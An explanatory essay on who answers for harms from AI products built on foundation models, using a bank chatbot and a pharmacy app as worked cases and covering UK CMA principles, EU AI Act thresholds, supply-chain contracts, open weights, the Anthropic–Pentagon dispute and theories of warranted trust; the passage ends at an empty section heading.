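# Accountability of AI firms for responsible deployment, and the role of trust in foundation model ecosystems

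## What does it mean for an AI firm to be accountable?

A foundation model is a large AI model that a firm trains on broad data and that it or others can adapt to many tasks. EU lawyers call it a general-purpose AI model. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are well-known model families. Few firms can afford to train a leading model, but many build products on one, so the company that made the model is often not the one whose name the public sees. When such a product does harm, it can be hard to say who must answer for it, and to whom.

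A typical case is a bank whose customer chatbot runs on a model rented from an AI company. Each time a customer types a question, the bank's software sends it to the AI company's model and shows the reply under the bank's logo. The AI company is the developer, the bank is the deployer and the customer is the user. Suppose a customer asks whether the bank charges a fee for repaying a loan early. The chatbot replies that it does not, the customer repays the loan, and the bank charges a £400 fee.

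A customer who loses money because of a chatbot's answer will want the money back. She may also want to know how it happened, whether anyone had tested the chatbot, and whether other customers got the same answer. A refund would not answer those questions.

### Bovens's definition

People often use "accountability" as little more than a term of praise. By 2007 its meaning had become so broad that Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, likened the word to a dustbin full of good intentions. Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough to determine whether an organisation was accountable, so he defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

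The forum can be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. It must be specific, so publishing information for the general public does not count. The actor must also feel obliged to give the account. This obligation can be formal or informal, and an organisation can impose it on itself, for example by volunteering for an audit.

Scholars disagree about whether the last element, consequences, is necessary. Some think that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sided with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because without it the actor is only providing information without any commitment. He chose the softer word "consequences" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but are good at getting people redress. The forum need not impose the consequence itself. For example, an audit office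 can expose waste, and a parliament can then put pressure on the minister. Bad publicity can also count as a consequence, but a hostile press alone does not make an AI firm accountable, because the firm usually has no obligation to answer journalists.

Bovens was writing about European public bodies, where officials answer to ministers, ministers to parliament, and parliament to voters. An AI firm has no such chain above it. The definition still applies to firms because a forum does not have to be the actor's superior; courts, for example, judge people they did not appoint.

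He also distinguished accountability from consultation. Accountability concerns past conduct. A developer that polls the public on how its next model should behave is seeking advice, which may be worthwhile, but nobody is judging what it has done. Accountability still affects future conduct, since an actor that expects hard questions tends to adjust beforehand.

### Five checks, and the £400

The definition gives five questions to ask about any AI product: who is accountable, to whom, for what, by what standard, and with what consequence. The answers below are for the loan fee and assume that the bank is British. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is the UK's competition and consumer regulator, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises the conduct of UK financial firms.

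| Check | The bank | The model's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers? | The bank, as a company | The developer, as a company |
| To whom? | The customer, the courts, the CMA, the FCA | The bank, under their contract; regulators, as far as their powers reach |
| For what? | The wrong answer, and how the bank tested and watched the chatbot | The model's weaknesses, and what it told the bank about them |
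| By what standard? | Consumer law, which requires accurate information about prices | The contract, and consumer law where it applies |
| With what consequence? | Compensation, or a fine | A contract claim, or a lost client |

The bank's accountability is easier to describe. The CMA told businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. (An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as processing a refund, as well as producing text.) So the bank cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the developer. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide turnover.

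The developer's column in the table is vaguer, and the customer hardly appears in it. She has no contract with the AI company and no obvious way to question it. The bank's position is also more complicated than the table suggests. The customer cares about her £400, the FCA about whether the bank treats borrowers properly in general, and a court about what the law required at the time. Bovens called this the problem of many eyes. Several forums judge the same conduct by different criteria, so an organisation can satisfy one and fail another.

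### Responsibility, liability and transparency

Three neighbouring words often stand in for accountability, and each can be present without it.

Responsibility concerns who did something, or whose job it was. An engineer at the developer who knows that the model muddles loan terms and releases it anyway bears some responsibility for the £400, but no customer, court or regulator may ever ask them about it. Conversely, the bank's chief executive, who has never looked at the chatbot's code, may have to explain it to a parliamentary committee. "Responsible" can also describe a character, a willingness to act fairly and openly. A developer may be responsible in this sense and still answer to nobody. Much praise and blame of AI firms mixes these two ideas. In a 2010 paper, Bovens argued for keeping them apart, with one line of study for how organisations behave and another for whether the arrangements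 for calling them to account work.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to pay a penalty. If the bank refunds the customer in a settlement without admitting anything, it has met its liability without explaining what it did. Conversely, the bank may have to explain itself fully to an ombudsman who cannot order payment, and accept public criticism, without owing any money.

Transparency is what AI firms offer most readily. Developers typically publish a system card with a new model, reporting its capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Anyone can read the card, but publishing it does not give readers the right to question the developer or act on the answers. Bovens considered openness necessary for accountability, because forums (those who hold an actor to account) need information, but not sufficient. Accountability does not always require publicity either. A bank that must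 give its test records to the FCA in confidence is accountable to the FCA, even though the public does not see them.

### How the idea entered policy on foundation models

In March 2023 the UK government asked its regulators to apply five principles to AI, one of which was "accountability and governance", as the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023) case page records. The authority opened a review of foundation models that May. On 18 September it published seven principles of its own, in the CMA's *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*. Most of them were about competition, such as access to computing power and the freedom to switch between models. The one at the top of the list read: "FM developers and deployers are accountable for outputs provided to consumers." (FM stands for foundation model.)

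The authority argued that a firm has less reason to spend money on preventing harm if it is not accountable for its part in a supply chain, and that customers can get redress more easily when they know who is accountable. It expected this accountability to increase confidence in AI products.

The CMA's *AI Foundation Models technical update report* (2024) sets out firms' replies on accountability. Developers pointed to measures they already took, such as red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. One developer said deployers should understand how they were using AI, and the risks, before launching anything. Some firms wanted malicious users to be held accountable for their own acts. The CMA agreed that users may be accountable too, but told developers and deployers to expect malicious users and design with them in mind. It also cited a 2023 McKinsey survey in which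 fewer than half of respondents said their organisations were doing anything about inaccuracy, the risk they considered most relevant. That finding is in tension with the developers' assurances.

In April 2024 the CMA cut the seven principles to six and reworded this one. The new text, which the CMA (2024) repeated in a strategic update later that month, is "FM developers and deployers are accountable for FM outputs." The headline no longer mentions consumers, so on its face the principle also covers outputs that only a business sees. But the explanation beneath it is narrower. Developers and deployers are to take responsibility for what they control, and to take the positive action necessary to protect consumers. Under the 2023 wording, both the bank and the developer were accountable for the false statement about the fee. The developer could argue under the 2024 wording that it controlled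 the model's training, while the bank controlled the list of fees. The CMA also set out a duty for developers to pass information to deployers, and for deployers to pass it to users, but added that "transparency alone is not sufficient."

The principle meets two of the five checks, because it identifies who answers and for what. It provides no forum, no right to ask questions and no consequence. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2024) update paper only "urges" firms to comply, and the law firm Mills & Reeve advised that the principles are not binding in themselves. By Bovens's definition, the principle alone makes nobody accountable. Accountability has to come from consumer law, and in April 2024 the CMA was still waiting for Parliament to let it fine firms directly for breaking that law. In the same paper, the CMA was concerned that businesses had begun to argue that they were not responsible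 for what the AI tools on their own websites told people, and it cited the case of Air Canada, which was liable for its chatbot's bad advice.

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gave the CMA the power to fine. The CMA had also suggested guidance on chatbots, and on 9 March 2026 it issued its guidance on AI agents, which compares them to employees. A companion paper, the CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), confirmed that the foundation model principles, including accountability, still applied to agents.

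Since then the CMA has mostly acted alongside other regulators. On 30 October 2026 it joined the FCA, the data protection regulator and the communications regulator Ofcom in a statement from the DRCF, the four regulators' joint forum. The statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), covers how existing law applies to personal AI agents. On 16 November the DRCF (2026) published a letter to ministers on what the regulators expect of firms that bring such agents to market. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the DRCF's complaint that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators." These statements, guidance and letters do not include a decision against a named firm, so it is still a guess how the CMA would judge a developer, as opposed to a bank.

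The FCA may regulate AI developers sooner. Technology companies could come under financial regulation once their agents arrange borrowing, make payments or invest for people, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). If an AI company's own agent replaced the bank's chatbot and repaid the loan for the customer, the developer's column in the table might start to look like the bank's.

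### What "responsible deployment" covers

The regulators' letter to ministers is about "responsible deployment", a phrase that AI firms also use freely. It has no agreed definition, but it usually means some version of five jobs, which run from before a product's release to the end of its life.

Testing comes first. The developer red-teams the model. The bank, which knows its own products, can ask the chatbot several hundred questions about fees and compare the answers with its price list. The CMA wants businesses to use such results to fix an agent before customers use it, and to check that a supplier has done its share.

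Safeguards catch errors that testing missed. The bank might make the chatbot take every fee from a database instead of composing an answer, or pass any question about a contract to a member of staff. Limits on use are cruder and often more effective. For example, blocking the chatbot from moving money prevents it from making mistaken transfers. The CMA found in March 2026 that businesses were mostly deploying agents with narrow authority over anything that touched consumers and frequent handovers to humans. The FCA has since pressed for clear limits on agents in finance and published examples of good and poor practice (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*).

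Someone has to monitor an AI agent after its release. For the CMA, this means that a person with suitable experience regularly reads the agent's exchanges with customers, along with complaints and feedback. The authority's 2024 report added a way for users to flag bad outputs so that the firm can deal with them. The bank would learn from this monitoring that the £400 customer was one of three hundred.

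The next step is to correct problems. The CMA advises businesses to do this quickly, for example by refining the prompts (the standing instructions that steer the model), and to act faster still where an agent reaches many people or vulnerable ones. It doesn't say when a business must switch an agent off, though withdrawal is the hardest part of responsible deployment for a firm. Firms also differ in their ability to withdraw a system. The bank can take down its chatbot in an afternoon, and a developer can cut off access to a model that it rents out, but a developer that has released a model for anyone to download has little control over what happens next.

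### A disputed standard

Suppose the bank did all five jobs and the chatbot still got the fee wrong. Has it failed?

One view is that a bank is at fault whenever its AI agent gives a customer a false answer, however carefully the bank tested it. The customer can prove the error with a screenshot but cannot see the test records, and a bank is responsible for a clerk's mistake even if it trained the clerk well. The opposing view is that some errors are unavoidable. In 2024 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) thought it unlikely that models could be stopped from inventing things altogether. If every error counts as a breach, careful and careless banks are treated alike, and some careful firms may decide not to deploy at all. The CMA's guidance contains both standards. Businesses must take "appropriate steps" to train an agent, and they are responsible in any case if it does something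 illegal. Perhaps the two standards should carry different consequences, with a refund for any wrong answer and a fine for a careless process.

That would still leave open what counts as careful. One organisation the CMA consulted thought the deployer should work out how accurate its system needs to be. Another said that common benchmarks are hard and expensive to build, and that firms may have no incentive to build and share them. Together, these views leave the bank to set the standard for its own conduct, which is odd for an actor that a forum is supposed to judge. The FCA's examples of good and poor practice remove some of that choice, but only for financial firms in the UK.

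## Who answers when several firms stand behind one AI product?

The bank's chatbot in the loan example involved two firms, but many AI products involve more. Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks her pharmacy's app whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The app replies that she can. The two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding, and a few days later she is in hospital.

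The pharmacy bought the app from a start-up, which had built it around a medical version of a general model. A health-software firm had made that version by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, in this case old pharmacy conversations. A large AI company had developed the general model, and a cloud company ran it.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
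|---|---|---|
| Data and computing suppliers | What they sold, and to whom | The data or machines, before training |
| Developer | Its training data and test results, and customers' traffic if it runs the model itself | The model, its safeguards and its terms of use |
| Hosting service | Accounts and volume of use, sometimes the text | Who has access, and which version runs |
| Firm that adapts the model | Its own data and tests, but little about the original training | How the adapted model behaves |
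| App builder | Its code, and the answers it gets in testing | Instructions to the model, links to databases, warnings |
| Deployer (the pharmacy) | Its customers, their prescriptions and complaints | Whether to offer the app, and how closely staff supervise it |
| User | The answer on her screen | Whether to act on it |

The pharmacy knows the patient's prescriptions but cannot alter the model, and the firms that can alter it know the least about her.

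One company can fill several of these roles. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, describes seven common arrangements. A company that builds everything in-house has the most control and a clear responsibility for the risks. A developer that offers its model through an API (a connection through which customers' software sends questions and receives answers) keeps much of that control, because it can monitor use and block some of it. A developer that sells the whole system, including the model, gives up much of that control. Researchers have documented few of these relationships in practice, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), so an investigator in the warfarin case might have to start by finding out who the suppliers were.

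### The problem of many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Blaming whoever is at the top can be unfair, and blaming everyone equally lets the worst offenders off too lightly. Thompson preferred to judge officials individually, by what they had contributed and could have known.

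Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea of many hands to computing in 1996, as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, the temptation to blame the computer, and software companies' practice of owning their programs while refusing liability for them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, returns to the four barriers and argues that machine learning adds new difficulties. For example, an engineer can often trace a bug in ordinary software to a line of code, but no line of code in a language model makes it say that taking ibuprofen is fine.

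Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh argued in 2023 that AI supply chains change the problem of accountability because the people involved work for separate companies. A minister can order staff to explain what happened, but a pharmacy that uses an AI product can't order the AI company to do so unless a contract provides for it, and it may not know which AI company to ask. Cobbe and her colleagues described an "accountability horizon", meaning that a firm can usually see its direct suppliers and customers but not much beyond them.

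*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains why firms in such a chain also do a poor job of warning each other about risks. They keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons. A firm may not realise that it has created a risk. Some risks arise only when one firm's technology is combined with another's, so they do not appear until somebody uses the product. The old pharmacy conversations and the original model, for example, could each have looked harmless alone.

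David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI practitioners, who consistently acknowledged harms but thought they were "another person's job to address", in a phrase Brown quotes. Interviews with 27 people cannot show how common this attitude is, but it is what one would expect in a chain where nobody sees the whole.

### Five rules for dividing the duty

In the warfarin case, the developer's tests had shown that its model sometimes missed dangerous drug combinations, and the developer had noted this in its documentation. The health-software firm fine-tuned the model to give friendlier answers and refer fewer people to doctors, which made the fault worse without anyone noticing. The start-up could have linked the app to a database of drug interactions for a few thousand pounds a year. The pharmacy had planned to have a pharmacist check answers about prescription drugs but dropped the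 plan to save money.

One rule is that each firm answers for what it controls, which is roughly the position the CMA took in 2024. This seems fair, since no firm has to answer for something it could not have changed. But four firms here controlled something that could have prevented the harm, so control alone is not enough to determine which of them is at fault. The rule also gives firms a reason to give up control, because a developer that never looks at how customers use its model would have less to answer for than one that watches closely.

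If responsibility depends on knowledge, the developer looks worse because it found the fault first. It can reply that it told its customers, so the health-software firm knew as well. But this rule lets a firm escape responsibility by not testing. The health-software firm never measured the effects of its fine-tuning, so strictly speaking it knew nothing about them. Lawyers usually address this by counting what a firm ought to have known, which requires somebody to decide how much testing a careful firm would do.

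Economists tend to favour putting the duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Here that is the start-up, because a database subscription costs far less than retraining the original model. A famous American case, which Brown cites, follows somewhat similar logic. In 1916 New York's highest court held that the Buick Motor Company should have tested the parts of a car before selling it, which neither the buyer nor the local dealer could have done. The weakness of this approach is that the cheapest fix is often obvious only after the harm has happened. The next accident might involve a wrong dose of paracetamol for a child, which a database of drug interactions would not catch.

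Profit is a cruder guide. The argument for using it is that a firm that gains from a product should pay for the harm it causes, and will usually have the money to do so. The pharmacy probably gained most, because the app saved it staff time. The developer may have earned a fraction of a penny from the patient's question, and if profit were the only test, a developer that gave its model away would owe nothing, however bad the model was. Profit makes more sense as one factor among several. In 2018, Natali Helberger, Jo Pierson and Thomas Poell proposed dividing responsibility between online platforms and their users according to each side's capacities, resources and knowledge, as well as profit.

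Under joint responsibility, the patient could demand an explanation, or her full compensation, from any of the firms, and they would divide the bill among themselves. This suits her best because she does not have to work out what went wrong inside a chain of firms she cannot see. The firms would object that the richest of them would end up paying for the others' carelessness. Each firm might also leave the checking to the next one.

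These rules conflict less than they seem to, because joint responsibility works well for the patient, while who had control and who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost are better guides to how the firms should share the cost afterwards. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* comes close to this position. It proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, without reducing what the organisation using the system owes. Somebody would still have to decide how much each factor counts when the factors point to different firms.

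### How existing schemes divide it

Brown suggested that regulators consider what information each firm can supply, who has the best incentive to deal with a risk, who is best placed to do so, and what contracts can settle. Where a developer offers its model only through an API, he thought a regulator could put the main duty on the developer, because nobody else can change the model or its data. Citing a group of European campaign organisations, he said deployers are better placed to arrange human oversight and to test a system for their own purpose. The same organisations warned that moving all the duties downstream would make AI systems less safe.

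Foundation models make it harder to divide accountability between developers and deployers. A developer can't easily foresee what hundreds of customers will do with its model, and a single fault can reappear in every product built on it. For a British regulator, the deployer is also likely to be in Britain and the developer abroad, possibly out of the regulator's reach.

The US government came to a similar view the following year. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the agency that advises the president on telecommunications, concluded that developers and deployers should both be accountable, because developers have knowledge that nobody else has and some risks appear only once a deployer has put the model to use. NTIA wanted developers to tell deployers what a model was for, and deployers to report back on what had happened. The Center for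 Data Innovation, which NTIA consulted, wanted regulators to concentrate on deployers, arguing that they make the decisions that matter most to society. NTIA did not adopt this position, but it left others to work out who should answer for what.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, campaign groups and academics, publishes a voluntary scheme called *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. It sorts a developer's tasks by how capable its model is and how it releases the model. The tasks include testing before release, documentation for the firms that build on the model, and a channel through which those firms and their customers can report problems. Application builders are supposed to assess the risks of their own products. The scheme divides practices into a "baseline" and further recommendations. Surprisingly, for a narrow model that anyone can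 download, the baseline calls only for documentation to follow industry standards. Telling builders about the model's limitations and how to reduce its risks is a further recommendation.

EU law goes further and draws a line between firms. The provider of a general-purpose model has legal duties, such as keeping technical documentation, and a firm that modifies somebody else's model can become a provider itself. The AI Act does not specify when this happens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) filled the gap with a two-part test. A firm becomes a provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, its potential for harm on a large scale). As an indication of such a change, the Commission uses computing power. It counts the arithmetic operations,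 or FLOP, that went into training, and the threshold is one third of the original model's total:

*modification compute > ⅓ × original training compute*

If the developer used 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold for a modifier is a third of that, or 2 × 10²⁴. A modifier that does not know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original model counts as a systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) if it does not.

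Fine-tuning on a collection of pharmacy conversations would fall far below these numbers, so the health-software firm would probably not become a provider of the model. A company further down the chain would still have duties. According to *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, a company that puts a model into a customer chatbot under its own brand is the provider of the AI system, a separate role with its own rules.

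A numerical threshold lets a firm work out in advance whether it is covered, but it is a poor measure of what the extra training did. The fine-tuning in the warfarin case was tiny, yet it may have mattered more to the patient than anything else in the chain. The Commission's wider test leaves some room for this, since a "significant change" is assessed case by case, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge points out. But the Act's duties for model providers concern general capabilities and large-scale risks, and a model that has become slightly worse at pharmacy might not qualify. The Commission accepted that few modifications would meet the threshold at first but expected more to do so later. Even a modifier that meets it has to document only what it changed, although the duties are heavier for models with systemic risk.

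The guidelines are not legally binding, but they show how the Commission will enforce the AI Act, which it has had the power to do since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that in June 2026 more guidance on duties along the chain was in preparation, and that EU lawmakers had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to late 2027 or 2028.

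### What contracts do

Firms also divide the duty among themselves by contract. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model. In an indemnity, one firm promises to cover another's losses from specified problems. In a disclaimer, a firm refuses responsibility for something, such as the accuracy of medical answers.

In the warfarin case, the developer's usage policy might prohibit medical advice that no professional has reviewed. The pharmacy would then have broken the policy when it dropped its pharmacist, and the developer could argue that it had never permitted the use. If the developer had also disclaimed accuracy, and the start-up had agreed to indemnify both the developer and the pharmacy, most of the risk would rest with the start-up, which is probably the firm least able to pay.

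Such terms are sometimes legitimate. A contract can require a supplier to hand over its test results or correct faults that a customer reports. Brown thought this division sensible where the deployer is better at spotting errors and the developer is better at fixing them. He also warned that developers are often much larger than their customers, who may have little chance to negotiate, as already happens with cloud computing. In its 2023 cybersecurity strategy, the Biden administration proposed to stop software makers from disclaiming liability by contract, partly because it wanted the firms best placed to act to do more.

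An indemnity binds only the firms that agreed to it. The patient was not a party to these agreements, so they cannot by themselves remove any claim she has against the pharmacy.

Contract terms can affect who counts as a provider under EU law. Suppose a developer supplies its model outside the EU and clearly excludes any use within it. If a customer then sells a product in the EU that contains the model, the European Commission treats the customer as the model's provider. It is uncertain who holds which duties after a model is fine-tuned, so *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a guide from the law firm Orrick, recommends that developers and licensees address this in their contracts.

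### When the developer publishes the model

A usage policy works best when the developer runs the model, because it can then notice a breach and cut the customer off. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. If the developer in the warfarin case had done this, it could have corrected the fault in its next version, but not in the copy behind the pharmacy's app. The Partnership on AI acknowledges that developers in effect lose the ability to shut down systems that others build on published weights. It asks them to build in safeguards that are hard to remove and recommends a licence that prohibits harmful uses, though a licence does little against someone the developer cannot identify.

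Defenders of open release reply that control by the firms using a model matters too. A firm with the right skills can examine an open model, repair a fault itself and share the repair, whereas customers of a closed model have to wait for the developer. Open models also give businesses an alternative to a few large suppliers. In 2023, Brown expected Amazon, Microsoft and Google to do very well from offering foundation models on their cloud platforms, because they already dominated cloud computing. EU legislators partly accepted this case and, citing research, innovation and growth, exempted free and open-source models from some documentation duties, except those with systemic risk.

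Open weights can help an investigation. Brown cites researchers who consider it vital to preserve a copy of an AI system as it was when the harm occurred. If the pharmacy's supplier runs a downloaded model, it can give that exact model to an investigator. The developer of a hosted model may have replaced it by then.

These are good reasons to publish models whose worst failures are limited and correctable. They are weaker for a model that could do great damage, because the developer cannot withdraw it after publication, however thoroughly it is inspected.

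### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A developer can also lose control of a model it hasn't published if a customer runs the model on the customer's own systems. This happened to Anthropic, the developer of Claude, whose dispute with the Pentagon became the best-known test of a usage policy.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

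In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive military systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the two restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early March.

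Anthropic based its argument on what a developer knows about its own model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, he argued that existing law had not anticipated some of what AI made possible. He denied that the company was second-guessing military operations and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

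The government's argument was about who should decide. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, objected to terms that restricted the military more than the law did. He was also unhappy with a suggestion, which he attributed to Anthropic's leaders, that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argued more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company should not embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". It said the people who set the terms of war should be those most accountable to the public.

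This is a serious point under Bovens's definition. Congress can question the Pentagon about how it uses AI and cut its budget, but no comparable body can make Anthropic justify the limits it sets. Yet this oversight is only as good as the law it rests on, and Amodei had complained that surveillance law had fallen behind. Hegseth had an easier answer in practice, telling Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. A developer can't limit a customer for long if its competitors will sell the same thing without the limit.

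The government had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, had given it no proper chance to respond, and had misapplied a law aimed at sabotage by adversaries. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. The judge accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but found that it could not impose such sweeping penalties.

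The appeals court in Washington sided instead with the Pentagon on 25 September, in a case about the 2018 Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. It held by two votes to one that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk, according to the opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, had worried at the May hearing that the model was unpredictable and might not work as the government wanted. This was awkward for Anthropic, which had cited Claude's unreliability as a reason for limits.

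According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had therefore defeated one designation in California but remained excluded under the other.

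## When is trust in an AI firm justified?

The US government argued in its dispute with Anthropic that it could not trust the company. Most people who use AI, however, already depend on firms they cannot check. The patient on warfarin could not inspect the model behind her pharmacy's app, and neither could the pharmacy. Whether they were right to rely on it depends on what trust is and what counts as a good reason for it.

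### What trust is, and what earns it

The most widely used definition of trust comes from management research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Someone who trusts expects the other party to do something that matters to her, whether or not she can monitor or control that party. Trust therefore requires something to be at stake, so a student who asks a chatbot for the capital of Peru when he already knows the answer isn't trusting it.

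People can also cooperate without trust. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague she distrusts because their manager would punish him for cheating her. Predictability isn't enough for trust either. Staff may keep bad news from a boss because they can predict that he will punish whoever brings it.

In this account, trustworthiness consists of three qualities that would justify trust. Ability is skill in a particular area. Integrity is keeping to principles that the person trusting finds acceptable. Benevolence is wanting to do that person good, "aside from an egocentric profit motive".

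Of ability, integrity and benevolence, ability is probably the easiest to judge in an AI firm, though it doesn't carry over from one task to another. A developer whose model writes excellent code may know little about drug interactions. A customer can judge integrity by comparing what the firm has said with what it has done. Benevolence is a poor fit because Mayer and colleagues illustrated it with a mentor who helps a protégé without any reward, and a company with millions of customers has no such attachment to any of them. It may treat them well, but usually because doing so is profitable. Mayer and colleagues did allow that some trust can develop when one of the qualities is weak, so a customer could still have grounds to trust a firm that is able and honest but motivated mainly by profit.

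### Well-placed trust

In a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that trust is valuable to the person who gives it only if it is well placed. Investors trusted Bernard Madoff, who stole their money, while some parents distrusted the MMR vaccine and exposed their children to measles. A campaign to raise trust would have helped the parents and hurt the investors. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill said, "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life," although companies and governments often talk as if more trust were always better.

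She also doubted that opinion polls help. A 2007 poll found that 90% of British respondents trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists. The poll measured attitudes, so it can't show whether the doctors deserved that trust. Surveys of trust in AI companies have the same limit. In her view, people need evidence of honesty, competence, reliability and motive that bears on a specific claim or promise. That evidence is hard to get because untrustworthy people have to hide that they are untrustworthy.

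Trust also comes in degrees. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use machines, defines calibration as how closely a person's trust matches what a machine can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Too little leads to disuse. Paper-mill operators, for example, rejected automatic controls that could have helped them. Trust should also be specific to the task. A pharmacy app might be right about opening hours 99% of the time and about drug interactions 80%, so a patient who trusts it equally on both has poorly calibrated trust, even if her average trust matches the app's average accuracy.

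A person's trust can be at the right level by luck. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) therefore call trust warranted if it results from the model's trustworthiness. If a user trusts a model because its app looks polished, her trust is unwarranted, even if the model happens to be good. The researchers propose measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring again. If the trust is warranted, it should rise when the model improves and fall when it gets worse.

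The patient's trust fails this test, and it was unwarranted even while the app's answers were good. When the health-software firm's fine-tuning made the answers worse, she could see no change, so she trusted the app as much as before.

The same test works for firms. If a developer halved its safety testing, would its customers trust it less? They need not notice the cut themselves, since an auditor or regulator could notice it for them. But if nobody would notice, the customers' trust has little to do with how the firm behaves and is hard to call justified.

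### How one kind of trust stands in for another

A user of an AI product may trust the model, the firm behind it, or the institutions that oversee the firm. In *Trust in foundation models and GenAI*, McKenzie, Janowicz and Kessler (2025) divide the first two into three kinds: epistemic trust in the training data, operational trust that the model works reliably and draws sensible conclusions from that data, and interpersonal trust in the people who built the model, chose its data and decided what it should aim for. They point out that users who don't understand how a model works have to trust the system and its makers instead.

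Lee and See note that people trust an engineer they have never met because of the training and regulation behind the profession. In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2021) apply this idea to the public, many of whom never knowingly deal with a particular AI system. They argue that the public's trust depends on a regulatory system that visibly works rather than on judging each AI.

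Substitution goes wrong when the institution has never examined the thing in question. The patient trusts pharmacists because they pass exams and hold licences, but she extends that trust to the app on the pharmacy's website, which has not been tested in that way. Trust in a model can mislead similarly, because a year of good answers is evidence about the model but almost no evidence about whether the firm looks after its users' data. The Pentagon arguably made the reverse substitution when it treated distrust of Anthropic as a reason to call Claude a security risk.

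Jacovi and colleagues argue that users who rely on somebody else's test of a model are trusting the test. That trust is justified only if a model must be able to do what it is supposed to do in order to pass. Tests that bad products can pass can mislead individual users and also drive good products out of a market.

### The market for lemons

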